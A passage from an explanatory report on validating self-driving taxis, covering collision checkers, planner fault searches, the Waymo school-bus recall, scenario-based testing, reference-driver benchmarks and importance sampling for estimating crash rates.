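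A checker can also cause crashes by rejecting safe plans. Suppose it checks ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million. At 25 mph, a million miles takes 40,000 hours and involves 1.44 billion checks, so the taxi brakes needlessly 1,440 times, or about once every 700 miles. If one in 200 of those stops leads to a rear-end crash, the checker causes about seven collisions per million miles. The example taxi's target is fewer than three from all causes. These rates are invented to illustrate how reliable a checker has to be.

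Braking more gently would reduce the harm. Suppose a driver follows the taxi at 30 mph, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². If the taxi brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs a gap of about 24 metres, but at 3 m/s² about 7 metres is enough. A checker could therefore start with light braking when a threat is uncertain and still distant, but not when a child is 12 metres away.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) describes two crashes in which motorcyclists ran into Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's system after the cars braked suddenly. Both happened in daylight, within the system's operating domain, and caused minor injuries. The filing does not specify whether the checker caused the braking, but needless braking is dangerous whichever part of the system causes it. Testers should count false vetoes per thousand miles and record, for each one, how hard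 the taxi braked and how close the vehicle behind was.

### Searching a planner for faults

To find out why the taxi failed a test, engineers can run the planner on both true and detected objects, as in the perception tests. If the taxi fails even with the true objects, the fault is in planning. If it fails only with the detected ones, either perception has to improve or the planner has to leave more room for perception errors.

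In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for planning faults in Baidu Apollo, an open-source Level 4 system. In every cycle, Apollo's planner selects one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights, and each scene has its own sequence of steps. The researchers read the code and found 80 possible transitions between scenes, including staying in the same one. They combined transitions with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles, ran the combinations in a simulator, and repeatedly altered the most promising cases to bring them closer to failure. They counted a test as hazardous if the car crashed, got stuck or failed to complete its trip.

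Of 20,635 tests, 520 were hazardous. The researchers sorted these into 156 distinct cases and traced them to 15 root causes. They patched four of the causes, and those problems disappeared without apparent side effects. Tracing failures to their causes is more useful to a developer than listing crashes, since one wrong assumption in the code can produce dozens of failures.

The 520 failures are 2.5% of the tests, but that is not a crash rate, because the search favoured scenarios likely to cause failures. The tests may also have missed causes beyond the 15 found. They ran 84% of the planner's functions but only 63% of its decision outcomes (the "yes" and "no" branches in the code), and they left out the transitions involving yield signs and valet parking. The other road users were all vehicles, so the tests did not cover cases like the child behind the van. Kim and colleagues tested version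 7.0 of the public code, which may differ from the software in Baidu's taxis.

### One model from camera to steering

This kind of search depends on code that people can read. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into a path has no list of scenes from which to build tests, and perhaps no list of objects. Engineers can't give it perfect perception to isolate a planning fault. After a crash, they may be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect a child or detected the child and drove on. After retraining, they have to repeat every test, even for rules that the previous version followed.

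In return, such a network loses less information between sensing and planning. In Tempe, Uber's software reduced a woman pushing a bicycle to "other, stationary", and the planner had only that label to work with. A network trained as a whole can respond to details without first labelling them, perhaps including a ball rolling out from behind a van. Kou and colleagues say end-to-end models generalise better to new situations. The modular highway system they analysed is a compromise, because engineers can still inspect what passes between its parts. Their development process also includes a validator that rejects unsafe paths and sends them back for further training.

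Proving that the network itself is safe is not currently practical, but a checker can examine each path the network produces. The safety argument then depends largely on that checker, which needs its own way of detecting people. It also needs a fallback for when it rejects a path, because a network that has just produced a path into a person may not produce a good alternative.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models add language to this design. They take in camera images and written instructions, and produce driving actions and an explanation in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examines the hazards these instructions create. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it, or to overtake where there is no room.

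The researchers extended the usual hazard analysis for a model called SimLingo. For nine situations, including junctions, lane changes and reversing, they worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause. They also listed what should happen after a safe instruction, since a car that refuses every instruction would be useless. From this they built two reusable argument templates, one for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts suitable ones. Each template divides its claim by situation into claims narrow enough for test results to support.

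This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but the evidence is thin. All of it comes from CARLA, a driving simulator, and the case assumes one camera and other road users who move at random, whereas real drivers and pedestrians react to the car. Passengers will also phrase instructions in ways that the tests do not contain. If the model rejects all 300 dangerous instructions in a test, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 1% of such instructions, but only for instructions from the same mix. For a taxi, it seems safer to limit passengers to a few commands, such as a change of destination or a request to stop. The templates deal with instructions, so they do little to show that the model slows beside a parked van when nobody has told it to.

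The model's explanations also need testing. When the model generates the explanation "slowing for a pedestrian", the vehicle may have slowed for another reason. Engineers can remove the pedestrian from the simulated scene and check whether the vehicle still brakes.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down its other side past the stop arm. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. That may explain why the car started to go around the bus, but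 it then passed the extended arm.

A bystander's phone video brought the case to NHTSA's attention, and the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October. The video also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. The bus drivers had reported nothing. The footage showed 20 illegal passes since the school year began in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In one, a student was still in the road, according to the district's letter to Waymo, quoted in Government Technology.

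Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. The rule to stop for the bus conflicted with the rule to keep out of its way, and the software wrongly gave priority to the second. Because the change to prediction exposed a weakness in planning that had caused no known trouble before, the case is a good reason to rerun planning tests after changes to other parts of the software.

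A collision checker would probably not have intervened. Waymo reported no collisions, and its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses. The danger is that a child may cross assuming that traffic has stopped. A checker would have to include the legal rule itself, covering the duty to remain stopped.

Waymo's monitoring had flagged a car passing a bus on 22 September, and in October its engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles, so that staying still for the bus took priority over getting out of its way. Meanwhile, the Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were travelling to and from school. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to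 suspend service when it announced the recall because it considered the fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Temporarily limiting operating hours would have meant fewer rides, but it would have protected children while Waymo found out whether the fixes were sufficient.

It was not entirely true. School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the violation on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.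 The November fix, as Waymo described it, changed the ranking of two rules and could not have prevented this. Waymo could have required the car to get a second opinion, or to stay stopped whenever its own sensors detected a stop arm, whatever the remote worker said.

Perception may also have played a part. In a statement carried by FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. If a car can identify the signals with certainty, it does not need outside confirmation.

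In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The problem therefore continued, but it did not necessarily get worse, because the defective release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards was longer. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), and NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later ones.

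Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and the Austin passes were found only because the district reviewed its video. A comparison with human drivers would not be conclusive either, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. The most informative figure would be the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, which Waymo could calculate from its logs and the school districts could check against their camera footage.

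## Building a scenario set and deciding when it is enough

A taxi that handles one parked van correctly may fail at the next, where the gap is narrower or the child runs faster. So engineers collect many such situations, vary each one and test the taxi on the variations, mostly in simulation. They also have to decide how many variations are enough and what counts as a pass.

### From a sentence to a runnable test

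Test engineers describe a scenario at three levels, following a scheme from PEGASUS, a German research project on automated highway driving. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a child steps out from behind a parked van into the taxi's path". A logical scenario turns the words into parameters, each with a range. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so a simulator or a track crew can run and repeat it.

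| Parameter | Range (logical scenario) | Value in one test (concrete scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from taxi to child when the child steps out | 5–50 m | 12 m |
| Child's speed | 0.5–5 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Gap between the van and the taxi's path | 0.5–3 m | 1.5 m |
| Child's height | 0.8–1.7 m | 1.1 m |
| Height of the sun above the horizon | 0–60° | 8° |
| Rainfall | 0–7.6 mm per hour | 0 |

The rain limit comes from the example taxi's operating domain, and the other ranges are illustrative. The table leaves out the taxi's own speed because fixing it at 30 mph would stop the engineers from testing whether the taxi slows down for the van.

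*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) describes MUSICC, a British scenario database. MUSICC stores a logical scenario as one file that a simulator can run and a second file that records how likely each parameter value is.

ISO 34502, the international standard for this kind of testing, was published in 2022 and uses the same three levels. Developers following it identify the factors that create risk, derive critical scenarios from them and test the system in those scenarios. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), the standard lets developers set the objective either as a limit on how often the system behaves hazardously or as a requirement that it match a model of a competent driver.

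### Where scenarios come from

| Source | What it offers | How it is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Crash records | Situations that really hurt people | Few details of the seconds before impact, many unreported minor crashes, and mostly human errors |
| Driving logs | Exact speeds and movements, including near misses | Hardly any serious conflicts, and only the streets and hours someone drove |
| Hazard analysis | Dangers that have not yet occurred | Nothing the analysts left out of their diagrams |
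| Expert lists | Years of experience, quickly collected | Too many memorable cases and too few dull ones |
| Language models | Many varied descriptions at little cost | Situations that are common in text, whether or not they are common on roads |

Crash records are useful for studying conflicts that other people start, because human drivers will still run red lights in front of driverless taxis. They are much less useful for finding errors that only a machine would make, such as pulling over while a woman is under the car.

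Waymo's engineers start with a structured list of road users, manoeuvres, road features and traffic controls, and remove combinations that lie outside the operating domain or can't produce a conflict. They then check the remaining combinations against national crash databases and recordings of ordinary drivers.

When Waymo prepared to move from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco and central Phoenix, serious conflicts were too rare in its logs to compare the two areas directly, so its engineers counted conditions that could lead to conflicts. They found eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new area and 34% more street parking. They already had tests with pedestrians behind parked cars but few with double-parked vehicles, so they added more, including one in which a person jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

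Language models can also generate scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one model writes scenarios from the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings, and a second criticises them. A simulator runs the revised scenarios, and the results determine whether the program writes similar ones or tries something new. The researchers report that this finds more hazards than the baseline methods. But their scenarios arrange obstacles, waypoints and goals for autonomous systems in general, so the method still needs testing on city traffic. Language models also cannot reliably estimate how often a scene occurs, so engineers need logs or crash data for that.

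### A million tests for one child

If each of the six parameters can take ten values, the van scenario has one million (10⁶) concrete versions. If each takes 20 seconds to simulate, a thousand computers can run them all in less than six hours. With four more parameters, such as the child's clothing and the slope of the road, the total rises to ten billion, and the same computers need more than six years. This growth is called the "parameter explosion", and the van scenario is only one of many functional scenarios.

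Pairwise coverage requires far fewer tests. Engineers choose tests so that each value of one parameter appears at least once with each value of every other parameter. Six parameters with ten values each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, for a total of 1,500. A single test covers 15 of these, so at least 100 tests are necessary. Software can usually build a complete set with fewer than 200.

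This works well if one or two unusual conditions are enough to cause a failure. But the taxi might fail only with one particular combination of sun height, child's height and gap to the van. The six parameters have 20,000 such three-way combinations, and 150 tests can cover at most 3,000 of them, or 15%. Failures can also lie between the chosen values. If the engineers test distances of 10 and 15 metres, they never test a child appearing at 12.

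Another approach is to sample parameter values as often as they occur in real traffic. The share of tests that fail then estimates the share of real encounters that would go wrong, which pairwise testing can't do. But a combination that occurs in one encounter in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. Importance sampling can help by testing rare cases more often and then giving each one less weight in the estimate.

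The engineers also have to sample related values together. In winter, for example, the sun is low when children walk to school. If a program samples the sun's height and the number of children separately, it will make the dangerous combination of low sun and many children look rarer than it is.

Kusano and colleagues reduce the number of tests by leaving out differences that should not affect the result. For example, when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, the result should be much the same on a five-lane road as on a two-lane road. Parked cars that hide the driveway may change the result, so the engineers vary those. They ended up with more than 13,000 concrete scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix. They did not weight the scenarios by frequency because they did not intend to estimate a crash rate.

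Developers have to judge which differences between scenarios matter, but a neural network may react to a difference that a person would ignore. Developers can check their judgements by running a random sample of the variations they left out.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Coverage measures apply only to parameters that someone has listed. A set can cover every pair of values in the table and still contain no smoke. To estimate how much is missing, engineers can borrow the Good-Turing rule, which Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953:

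chance that the next encounter brings a new condition ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of recorded encounters and n₁ is the number of conditions seen exactly once. Suppose analysts review 20,000 encounters with pedestrians and note the triggering condition, if any, in each. If 40 conditions appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter involves a new condition is about 40/20,000, or 0.2%.

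This works because any encounter in the log can be treated as if it came next. It would bring a new condition only if that condition appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 20,000 encounters, or 0.2%. If another 15 conditions appear exactly twice, a standard 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 0.12% to 0.28%.

The earlier perception requirement allowed the taxi to detect a pedestrian too late in only one encounter in 15,000. If one encounter in 500 involves a new condition, and one in 30 of those leads to late detection, new conditions alone would use up the whole allowance. At one pedestrian encounter per 1,000 miles, the fleet of a hundred cars would meet up to 44 new conditions in a year.

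The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **The encounters are independent.** If the same taxi passes the same strange roadworks ten times in a morning, the log shows a condition seen ten times, and the estimate comes out too low. Counting each place once a day reduces this error.
- **Future encounters resemble past ones.** A new city, the first snow or a retrained perception network can all bring conditions that the old log gives no reason to expect.
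- **The labels are consistent.** If one analyst writes "low sun" and another writes "glare", a single condition may count as two rare ones. Very broad labels have the opposite effect and hide new conditions inside old ones.
- **Somebody notices the condition.** If the taxi never detects a child and nothing happens, the log may contain no encounter at all.

The rule also gives no information about severity. A new condition may be a harmless reflection or a person lying under the car.

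Waymo checked its scenario set against road tests. When a test driver took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the car was responding to someone else's action, and 106 of them, or 25%, had no counterpart in the set. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. A quarter is a lot to miss shortly before a launch, although Kusano and colleagues emphasise that the set already covered most of the events. The simulated car crashed in all of these cases, so an ordinary encounter would be much less likely to be missing from the set. The engineers added the missing scenarios, but they would have to repeat the review with fresh events to find out whether the expanded set is good enough.

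### What counts as a pass

Myers and Saigol propose a simple rule that a single collision fails the whole system if everyone else behaved reasonably. When someone else behaves unreasonably, even a good driver may be unable to avoid a crash, so for those tests Myers and Saigol score how severe the result is and judge many tests together.

For this they need three numbers for each functional scenario: how often it occurs, how likely each variation is, and how often society can tolerate harm of a given severity. The condition for passing is then, in simplified form,

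(how often the scenario occurs) × (share of its variations that end in such harm) ≤ tolerable rate

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the regulator tolerates one serious injury from this cause in 100 million hours. A self-driving taxi may then seriously injure the child in at most one in 10,000 of these events, with each variation of the event weighted by how often it occurs. If children actually run out five times as often as assumed, a taxi that just met this limit would cause five times the tolerated number of serious injuries.

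A reference driver avoids the need for these frequencies, because the taxi only has to do as well as the model in the same scenario. Myers and Saigol see two drawbacks. Building the model and showing that it is right is a hard problem in itself. If the taxi has to match the model in every scenario, developers may also end up copying it instead of finding something better.

### Waymo's attentive driver

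Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is always attentive, which no real driver is. Its response times come from recordings of people who were looking at the road when a conflict began, and it reacts sooner when danger develops more abruptly. It can brake, swerve left or swerve right, and Waymo uses whichever turns out best, although a human would have to choose without knowing the result.

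The test covers conflicts that another road user starts. In each scenario, Waymo records whether the system collides and whether the model does, and estimates the risk of serious injury. For adult pedestrians and cyclists, a collision counts as a serious injury event if that risk is at least 10%. For children, the threshold is 1.5%. The model also reacts faster in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter there.

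Waymo sorted the 13,000 scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and required the system to do at least as well as the model on both counts in each group. The system passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't give the scores, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

The engineers also check whether a good driver does better on the scenarios than a worse one. They slow the model's responses and test whether it then fails significantly more often in each group of scenarios. If it does not in one group, they add scenarios to that group. This is a useful test of whether a set is large enough, because even a large set reveals very little if every driver passes it.

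In a 2022 study, Waymo researchers led by John Scanlon simulated both drivers in reconstructed fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts the car entered, the risk of serious injury fell by 93% with Waymo's system and by 84% with NIEON, which makes NIEON a demanding benchmark. Waymo's system left less than half as much risk as NIEON, 7% compared with 16%, but with only 16 conflicts, one or two severe cases could account for much of the difference. Waymo also developed both drivers and ran the comparison.

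### Michigan's driving test

Outsiders can run a scenario test without access to the software. The University of Michigan's Behavioral Competency Test works like a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. Liu and colleagues grade each case by how hard the car would have to brake or otherwise manoeuvre to avoid a collision, compared with what human drivers do in recorded traffic. They leave out cases that need almost no response and cases where nobody could avoid a collision, and sample the hardest of the rest most densely.

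They tried the test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation. The set contained 783 cases, each run three times, and one collision was enough to fail a skill. Liu and colleagues report that Autoware passed six of the 14. Some of the results were:

| Skill | Cases | Ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
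| Respond to a vehicle turning left across the path | 99 | 56% |
| Make an unprotected left turn | 91 | 3% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% |

Perception errors can't explain these failures, because the researchers gave the software the true positions of all road users. In the pedestrian tests, the car's normal speed was only 11 mph, and it could have avoided every collision by braking. The difference between the two pedestrian results suggests that Autoware relies heavily on people using crosswalks. Autoware is a research platform, so these results don't show how commercial self-driving taxis would perform.

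The researchers also track-tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, an older version of Tesla's driver assistance software. The car passed all ten cases, five with a dummy vehicle turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. The researchers acknowledge that this mainly shows that the test works on a real car. If the five child cases were a random sample, five passes would rule out only failure rates above 45%, with 95% confidence.

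Liu and colleagues claim 95% confidence that a system that passes the Michigan method's test of a skill will avoid collisions across the range of cases. Normally, 50 random cases without a collision would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. They can claim more because they assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, with a smaller margin for harder cases. The assumption is plausible for a planner that responds smoothly to distance and speed, but less safe for a neural network, which may handle a child at 12 metres and at 14 but not at 13. A tester can check it by running extra cases between the ones the car has passed.

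### Most crashes happen in ordinary conditions

Most of the Michigan cases are situations familiar to any city driver. Liu and colleagues justify this by citing a finding that over 90% of autonomous vehicles' crashes happened in ordinary conditions. They attribute the finding to *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles.

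If the figure holds for driverless taxis, unusual cases alone make a poor test set, but ordinary conditions are not necessarily more dangerous. Suppose 95% of all miles are ordinary and 90% of crashes happen on them. The other 5% of miles then account for 10% of crashes, or about twice as many crashes per mile. The figure also counts a scratched bumper the same as a death, and the most serious crashes may happen in a different mix of conditions. Some of the cars in the data had only driver assistance, so a human was responsible for the driving.

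A developer needs two sets of scenarios. One should contain everyday driving scenarios in proportion to how often they occur, and the other should concentrate on the hazards that analysts have identified. Scoring each set separately prevents thousands of successes in easy scenarios from obscuring a failure in one where a child is partly hidden from view.

### Before the child appears

Waymo's test and the Michigan test measure how well a car responds once a conflict has begun. Each case in the Michigan pedestrian test, for example, starts when the pedestrian steps into the road. Philip Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this approach leaves out the caution a careful driver shows before a conflict begins, and the collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is one of his main examples.

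At about 8:30 that morning, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into the next street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB, the nine-year-old girl came from the last of these cars, and the Waymo car hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and did not need an ambulance. She came from the Waymo car's left, so she had probably almost cleared its path, and a car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her.

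In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says the girl "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a tall SUV" and that it contacted NHTSA the same day. Waymo also concluded from its model that a "fully attentive human driver", as Education Week quotes the company, would have hit the child at a higher speed than its car did.

That may well be true, but the comparison starts with both drivers already travelling at 17 mph. Suppose a child appears 5.5 metres ahead and every driver brakes at 8 m/s². A self-driving car at 17 mph that responds in 0.3 seconds hits the child at about 6 mph, while a human at the same speed who responds in 0.5 seconds hits the child at about 12 mph. But if the same human had slowed to 10 mph beforehand, they would stop about two metres short of the child.

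Koopman considers models like NIEON useful but too narrow for deciding whether a crash was avoidable. He argues that a careful driver treats a child stepping out between cars as a normal part of the school run. He also acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether the car had already adjusted its driving. It was going 8 mph below the limit, perhaps as a precaution or perhaps because it was still accelerating after the turn. NHTSA is trying to find out, and has asked Waymo, among other things, how its cars identify school zones and how they detect and classify groups of children.

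Counting collisions can make a more cautious car look worse. When Waymo compared two software releases, the newer one had more simulated collisions in one group of pedestrian scenarios. The older release braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the newer one braked earlier and harder. But compared with the reference driver, the newer release had only one more collision, because the change also affected when the reference driver began to respond. This suggests that the reference driver starts from the situation the system has created, so if the system approached too fast, the reference driver would start at that speed too.

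Developers can fix part of this by starting the scenario earlier. In the van example, the test could begin 100 metres before the van, with children on the pavement and a crossing guard in view, and let the taxi choose its own speed. In some runs a child would step out, and in others nobody would. The engineers would score the taxi's speed past the van in every run, so it would lose marks for passing too fast even when nobody steps out. They would also check that it does not crawl past every parked vehicle.

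The reference driver would also have to drive the approach, where it is harder to say what a careful driver does. Waymo could base its response times on drivers who were watching the road. Recordings show how fast people drive past schools, but many of them drive too fast, so someone has to decide which drivers were careful enough to copy.

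## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Passing a set of chosen scenarios does not show that a taxi meets its safety target, because the target is a rate and the scenarios do not correspond to any number of miles. For the example taxi, the target was at most one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. To predict the crash rate before release, engineers have to find out how the taxi can crash and how often it would do so in real traffic.

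A method that is good at finding rare failures can be useless for estimating how often they occur, and vice versa. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats these as separate tasks and notes that acceptance and certification depend on the probability of failure.

### Training a program to cause a crash

Suppose the taxi hits a child once in a million passes of the parked van. If engineers simulate passes at random, almost all the simulations will end safely. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied this method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to a simulated car approaching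 a crosswalk at 25 mph.

In the crosswalk test, the program controls how the pedestrian accelerates at each moment and adds errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian. It loses points at every step, and loses more the further the movement or the error is from normal. A collision ends the run with no further penalty. A run without a collision loses another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre left between car and pedestrian, so a near miss scores better than a wide one. The highest-scoring run is therefore the collision that needs the least unusual movements and errors.

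The driving model in this test ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the search found collisions caused by this flaw. The search could find the same flaw in a self-driving taxi that passes parked vans too fast.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried the method on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They also tested a diffusion model, a type of generative network, which they trained on the error patterns that brought the vehicles closest together. They then generated new patterns with it, kept the most dangerous 30% and trained it again.

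| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | No collision found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

### Why a count of failures is not a rate

The 94.6% figure measures how well the program finds crashes, not how often the truck would crash in real cut-ins. The program had learned which errors cause a crash and kept producing them. It had also settled on one pattern of failure, so hundreds of collisions may reveal only one problem. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of failure searches.

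The diffusion model found far fewer collisions, but they were more varied and came from much more likely errors. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five are more useful to the engineers because better planning could have prevented them. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had already found that stress testing tends to find similar failures repeatedly and to produce unavoidable crashes. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the scoring.

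Only the random runs can be used to estimate how often collisions occur. There were no collisions in 2,000 runs, so by the rule of three, the collision rate in such cut-ins is below 0.15%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the assumed sensor errors, which Warner and colleagues set at the largest a sensor could have and still meet its specification. At 50 metres, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres.

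The search gives no failure rate, but engineers do not need one for debugging. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another, which could help engineers find what a software update has broken.

### Making dangerous events common and correcting for it

Engineers can estimate a crash rate with importance sampling. Say a child runs out from behind the van in one pass out of 10,000. The engineers simulate 1,000 passes and make the child run out in half of them. Five of those 500 runs end in a crash. The raw crash rate is 5 in 1,000, but the simulation made the child run out 5,000 times as often as in reality. Each crash therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, and the estimate is one crash in a million passes.

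In general, let p(x) be the true probability of a run x, and q(x) the probability with which the engineers simulate it. Let f(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if not. The true crash probability μ is

μ = Σ f(x) p(x) = Σ f(x) [p(x) / q(x)] q(x)

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn with probability q, so the engineers can estimate it from n simulated runs:

estimate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

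This is correct on average, provided that q is above zero for every run that could both occur and end in a crash.

The possible saving is enormous. With plain sampling, the standard error as a share of μ is √((1 − μ) / nμ). If μ is one in a million and the engineers want a standard error of 20%, then

n = (1 − μ) / (0.2² × μ) ≈ 25 million

Now suppose an ideal scheme raises the crash chance to one in ten and gives every crash the same weight, 1/100,000. Then

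n = (1 − 0.1) / (0.2² × 0.1) = 225

About 22 of the 225 runs crash, and multiplying that share by 1/100,000 gives one in a million again. But the engineers would already have to know exactly how the crashes happen to design this scheme. Real schemes have unequal weights and need more runs.

### Changing only a few moments of traffic

Importance sampling gets difficult in traffic because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q for every manoeuvre the program altered. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes highway simulations in which nearby vehicles made about 381 manoeuvres per mile around one test car. If the program altered them all and each ratio were 1.05, the product after one mile would exceed 100 million. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on a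 few runs.

One solution is the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, in which nearly all vehicles behave like the human drivers in recorded traffic. At each moment, for every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, the program multiplies how often human drivers make it in that situation by how likely it is to end in a crash with the test car. It adds up these products for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total. With probability ε this vehicle still behaves naturally, and otherwise the program picks one of its dangerous manoeuvres. With the test car, the program altered only 6.5 manoeuvres per mile, or 1.7% of all manoeuvres.

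Natural behaviour always has a share ε of the sampling probability, so no single alteration can multiply the weight by more than 1/ε, which is 2 when ε is 0.5. This limit protects the estimate when the program misjudges which manoeuvres are dangerous. Such errors will sometimes happen because the program predicts the test car's reactions with a simple stand-in model. The method cut the number of tests needed about 500-fold for one simulated car and 6,000-fold for another.

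In 2023 the same group replaced the fixed rule with a neural network that learns when the selected vehicle should do something dangerous (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Such a network is hard to train because dangerous events are very rare in ordinary traffic, so the group removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of all time steps. The group rewarded the network for making the estimate more precise, not for causing crashes.

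The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Setting | Plain sampling | Dense reinforcement learning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track, with virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
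| Real car on an urban track, with virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the simulated highway tests, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs, about 20,000 times its true rate of 0.158 per million. If all those crashes had carried equal weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough. The method needed ten times as many because the weights were unequal, even though the scheme was carefully designed. The weighted results, including the mix of crash types, matched those from 234 million plain tests.

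### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu and colleagues use this approach in the Driving Intelligence Test, the companion to Michigan's test of separate driving skills. It measures a car's crash rate over whole trips through simulated traffic. To make the simulated drivers fallible, the researchers let each one occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjusted how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembled real records. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. The close match is encouraging, but the tuning probably accounts for part of it.

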